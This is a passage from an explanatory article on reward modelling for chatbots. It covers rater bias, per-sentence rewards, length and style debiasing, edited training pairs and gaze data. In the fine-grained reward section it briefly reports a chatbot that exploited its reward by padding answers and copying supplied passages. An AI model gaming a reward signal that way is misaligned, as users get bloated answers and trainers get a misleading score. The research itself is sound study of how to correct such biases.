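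That is accurate enough to track large changes during training. But if two responses deserve scores of 0.70 and 0.60, one error of that size could nearly erase the difference, and two in opposite directions could reverse the order. The check also doesn't test whether the rubric covers what users need, because the people and the judge both followed it.

Fact-checking aids are meant to help raters compare a claim with the evidence. Krishna and colleagues tried highlighting the source sentences most relevant to each clause. Accuracy was 93% without highlights and 92% with them, whether the highlights were generated automatically or picked by the researchers. Accuracy was already so high that the aids had little room to improve it.

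Highlights did save time at first. For the first five clauses of a summary, raters took a median of 116 seconds per clause without highlights, 85 with automatic ones and 60 with hand-picked ones. Preference raters meet new material in every comparison, so these early figures may apply to them better than the overall median, which barely changed. But the five raters who answered a questionnaire found highlights less useful when the source didn't support the clause, which is when a rater most needs help. Krishna and colleagues recommend telling raters to read the whole source, since relying on highlights could bias them.

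Expert raters can recognise some errors without searching. Their advantage should be greatest where a layperson couldn't spot the mistake even after careful reading. But experts cost more, they may tolerate jargon that a beginner wouldn't understand, and those in MultiPref still preferred longer answers.

### More raters and better records

Collecting more labels per pair reduces random noise, and Broukhim and colleagues estimate that good reliability takes about nine. But more labels don't remove a bias that raters share. Suppose a confident tone leads 60% of raters to choose the worse response. A majority of three raters will then be wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of nine will be wrong 73% of the time.

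Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply this reasoning to raters' condition while they work. They propose that people under sustained strain, for instance after reading many distressing conversations, may start to prefer responses that offer immediate emotional validation. If a fraction f of labels come from raters in that state, and the state raises the chance of choosing such a response by δ, the overall preference becomes

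p = p₀ + f × δ

where p₀ is the preference without the strain. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% preference becomes 53%, however many raters there are. A reward model that fits this exactly gives the favoured response an extra ln(0.53/0.47) = 0.12. If training multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr), as in the analysis by Shapira and colleagues, its odds against the other response rise by a factor of e^(0.12β). At β = 10, that is more than threefold.

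Shared working conditions also make a large workforce less informative than it looks. If N raters work in groups of n, and labels within a group correlate at ρ, the effective number of independent raters is

N_eff = N / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

For 1,000 raters in groups of 200 with ρ = 0.1, the formula gives about 48.

These values are all illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk have no rater data. Most public evidence of psychological strain comes from content moderation, and it is unclear how closely preference rating resembles that work. Their proposed audit would check whether preferences drift during a session, after a run of sensitive prompts, or when the instructions or the model change. It would use timestamps, session length, gaps between judgements and, where available, rater IDs. Testing directly whether a preference for validating responses grows with exposure would require data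 that only developers and their suppliers hold. The pilot they describe examines the writing of three versions of one open model, so it could detect the predicted style but not its cause.

Recording time and order is worthwhile even if this hypothesis is wrong, because the records would also show whether raters vote faster late in a shift or favour the response they saw second. The main risk is that developers could use the records badly, for example by setting a minimum voting time. That would discard quick, correct votes against obvious refusals, and some raters would simply wait until the minimum had passed. Developers should also test reward models on labels from people who worked under different conditions, because a held-out sample from the same raters contains the same bias.

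### Giving each passage its own reward

Fine-grained feedback changes what the rater records. Wu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to mark the errors in answers to factual questions, using supplied passages as the evidence. The workers marked three types:

- irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent text, which the researchers then assigned to parts of sentences;
- wrong or unverifiable facts, assigned to sentences;
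- missing information, which applied to the whole answer.

The researchers trained a separate reward model for each type. During reinforcement learning, the chatbot receives a reward at the last token of each segment:

Reward at token t = sum of w_k × R_k for every segment ending at t − penalty for drifting from the original model

For relevance and factual errors, the reward is +1 if the reward model predicts no error and −1 if it predicts one. Completeness gets a single score at the end of the response. The main weights were 0.3 for relevance, 0.5 for facts and 0.3 for completeness.

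Unlike an ordinary preference label, a factual reward model can score the sentences in the egg example separately. If it detected the error, it would subtract 0.5 at the end of the sentence claiming that eggs keep for three weeks. It would still add 0.5 for the correct sentence about shells, and it would add nothing for putting the tip in bold.

Workers rarely agreed on the exact boundaries of an error, but they agreed 83% of the time on whether part of a sentence was irrelevant and 92% of the time on whether a sentence had a factual error. Some of this agreement is due to chance, since two workers who each flagged a quarter of the sentences at random would agree 62.5% of the time.

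The researchers then compared the resulting chatbot with one trained on preference labels from the same workers. On 200 test questions, people found the fine-grained version's answers more complete in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. It also made fewer factual errors. Overall, people preferred it in 30.5% of cases (61) and the other version in 24.5% (49), with ties in the rest. Chance could easily produce a gap of that size.

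A second experiment more cleanly isolates the benefit of locating the reward. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, an early language model, to write less toxic text, with rewards from an automatic toxicity detector. One version got a single reward at the end. The other got a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in the toxicity score since the previous sentence. Both versions got the same total reward apart from a constant, so they differed only in the timing of the reward and a few training settings. Average worst-case toxicity fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards.

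Marking errors took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65, the same as collecting preferences. But in that time a worker either marked one answer or compared all six pairings of four answers, so the costs are equal per question but not per label. Training took about 1% longer. It takes more work to decide which errors matter for each new task and how much weight each deserves.

Those weights can make answers worse. Raising the relevance weight from 0.2 to 0.4 made answers about a third shorter, less factual and less complete, because the relevance model penalised useful background. Removing the relevance model altogether made answers 76% longer, and the chatbot copied large parts of the supplied passages. The answers evidently grew because the chatbot was rewarded for every error-free sentence.

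In 2025, CH-Wang and colleagues took the idea further by training a chatbot on their rewrites, which changed one passage at a time, with each version preferred to the one before it. Raters took 455 seconds per pair to choose a response and mark passages, only 9% longer than to choose alone. In a comparison judged by four people, a chatbot trained on the step-by-step edits scored 1634 on the Elo scale, against 1465 for one trained on ordinary preferences, which implies it would beat the other about 73% of the time. Training on only 277 of the 1,303 edits still gave 1620, so having more training pairs doesn't explain the result.

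The comparison used 263 human judgements, and the 95% interval for the gap ran from 4 to 247 points. The preference-trained version also skipped a preliminary round of training on the rewritten answers, although that round had no benefit on its own. CH-Wang and colleagues warn that standard DPO could fail badly on such similar pairs, and it is unknown whether the method would improve frontier models. Nikulkov's 2026 method gives scores partway through a response without any marking, but those scores come from ordinary labels and so would also miss whatever raters overlooked.

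### Subtracting length and style

The easiest remedies adjust a reward model using existing labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists three such remedies for length: dividing the score by the response's length, training the model to ignore length, and removing the effect of length afterwards with a regression.

Dividing scores by word count has a basic flaw: the zero point of Bradley-Terry scores is arbitrary. If a 100-word response scores 2 and a 300-word response scores 5, the short one wins after division, 0.020 to 0.017. Subtracting 3 from both original scores doesn't change the predicted preference between them, but the long one then wins after division, 0.007 to −0.010.

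*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) uses regression instead. It fits a smooth curve b(length) to the scores of many responses, giving most weight to responses of similar length, and treats the curve as the bias. The corrected score is

r_corrected = r − b(length)

Subtracting the average score for a response's length from its reward-model score is the counterpart of Arena's style control, and it has the same weakness. It can't separate bias toward length from the value of useful extra content. Suppose 200-word responses average 1.0 and 400-word responses average 1.6. A 400-word response that scores 1.8 beats a 200-word response that scores 1.3, but after correction their scores are 0.2 and 0.3, so the longer one loses. If useful extra content accounts for 0.4 of the 0.6 difference in averages, only 0.2 is bias, and the longer response should still win.

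Correcting for length can make scores less accurate. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes results from Bu and colleagues, who tested two methods in 2025. One balances length in the training data, and the other separates length from quality inside the model. Both made scores less dependent on length, but they also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where raters favoured the longer response.

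Fein and colleagues therefore set a narrower goal. Their reward model may score long and short responses differently, as long as padding doesn't make it prefer a wrong answer to a correct one. They train a simple probe to find the direction in the model's internal state that corresponds to length, then remove it. If h is the internal state and v is a direction of length 1, the basic operation is

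h_new = h − (h · v)v

They report that this closed the gaps they had measured without reducing the model's normal accuracy. The test used maths problems, where padding an answer can leave its correctness unchanged. In a medical explanation or a travel plan, extra words are much more likely to add something the user wants.

*Reward Bias Substitution* mainly argues that correcting one surface feature shifts the pressure to others. In the selection example from the previous section, a reward model gives weights of 0.8 to substance, 0.48 to length and 0.36 to formatting, all independent with a variance of 1. Picking the best of 16 responses raises substance by 1.41, length by 0.85 and formatting by 0.64 on average. Removing length from the reward helps in this example by increasing the gain in substance to 1.61, but it also increases the gain in formatting to 0.72. In real responses these features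 are correlated, which makes the outcome harder to predict.

Correcting a reward model for several features at once can partly help. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) measures length, paragraph breaks, overlapping words, exclamation marks and bold type, and adjusts the reward model while it is in use, without retraining. This method can only correct features that someone has thought to measure. Anyone using such a method must also judge when formatting is useful, because a reward model that ignores numbered steps won't reward a chatbot for using them, even where they help the reader.

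### Training on edited pairs

Edited pairs teach a reward model about a feature by example. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with training pairs in which neither response had the unwanted feature. They had GPT-4o add the feature to the rejected response, for instance by making the text vaguer, and left the preferred response unchanged. They then trained the reward models further on these edited pairs, mixed with some pairs from Arena.

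The models' average disagreement with human majorities fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their overall RewardBench scores barely changed. The results varied by feature:

| Feature | Change in disagreement with people (points) |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List-like structure | +4.7 |

The smaller changes are uncertain because people judged only 100 pairs per feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection, since the models hadn't favoured either feature more than people did.

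The design makes overcorrection likely because the added feature appears only in the losing response. A model therefore learns to treat the feature as bad, when the goal may be to treat it as neutral. The losing response was also worse before the feature was added, so the pair doesn't isolate the feature's effect.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, add ties to address the first problem. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as accuracy, then rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of them. These pairs teach the reward model what should count. For the ties, the researchers attach two existing answers to an unrelated question. Neither answer is now of any use, so any remaining difference in score must come from something superficial. The loss for a tie is

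L_tie = −½ [log σ(d) + log σ(−d)]

where d is the difference between the two scores and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^−d). (The combined formula in the paper has an extra minus sign, which would reward large differences.) The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

The new method raised the average RewardBench score of a Bradley-Terry model based on Gemma 2 9B from 79.1 to 85.5. Safety improved most, from 69.3 to 84.1, while ordinary chat fell slightly, from 97.3 to 96.3. An earlier method that also used artificial pairs scored higher on Chat Hard, at 69.2 against 65.8. In a version of the reward model that compares two responses directly, the new method beat the earlier one on 21 of 23 kinds of rewording or irrelevant addition that should not have changed the ranking.

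The tie method teaches a model that formatting can't make up for an irrelevant answer, though formatting may still count when the answer is useful. But the method relies on an AI model to identify which qualities are real, and the original labels came from GPT-4 through UltraFeedback. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the method would fix labels from people who had missed errors.

A planted cue makes it easier to tell whether such methods work, because researchers know what the model should ignore. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) tests its method by adding "Yes, you are right." to the start of a set share of the responses in HelpSteer3, such as 40%, and then checking whether reward models have learned to depend on the phrase.

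### Adding gaze to a reward model

A reward model could also receive information about where people look. In *Seeing Eye to AI*, Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues (2024) gave a reward model estimates of reading behaviour, such as total reading time per word, along with the text. One version placed these estimates before the text, and another added them to the model's numerical representation of each word.

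Accuracy at picking the preferred response rose in nearly every set-up. For Llama 3 8B, the best versions improved from 65.5% to 71.5% on OpenAssistant data and from 53.3% to 62.4% on HelpSteer2. On RewardBench, Llama 3 8B improved from 50.9 to 58.5 and Mistral 7B from 41.2 to 60.5.

The starting points were very weak. Random guessing scores 50 on RewardBench, and Qi and colleagues' models scored 66 to 76 with a base model a quarter of Llama's size, though they used different training data. Lopez-Cardona and colleagues trained on only about 6,000 pairs, so the extra values may have helped mainly because their models had learned so little.

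More importantly, none of the gaze data came from the raters. Two other models, trained on data from people reading ordinary material, predicted it from the text. Because the predictions are based only on the text, they can't show which passages a particular rater skipped. They may still make useful properties of the text, such as difficult wording, easier for a small model to use. The paper compares its models only with versions that had no predicted gaze data. Shuffling the predicted reading times between words would show whether their connection to the text matters.

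Real recordings contain more information, and mouse and gaze traces improved predictions of individual choices in IFLLM. But a model that predicts raters' choices better can also reproduce more closely their failure to read the whole response. Suppose 70% of raters stop before a final paragraph that contains the dose. A reward model that weights each paragraph by how many people read it gives the dose 30% of full weight, so training a chatbot on that model does little to make the dose correct.

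Developers could instead use the same recordings to match each label to the text the rater read. If a rater stopped reading halfway, the label is evidence about the first half, and the reward model could train on that half alone. The developer could then send the unread part to someone else and ask them about the dose.
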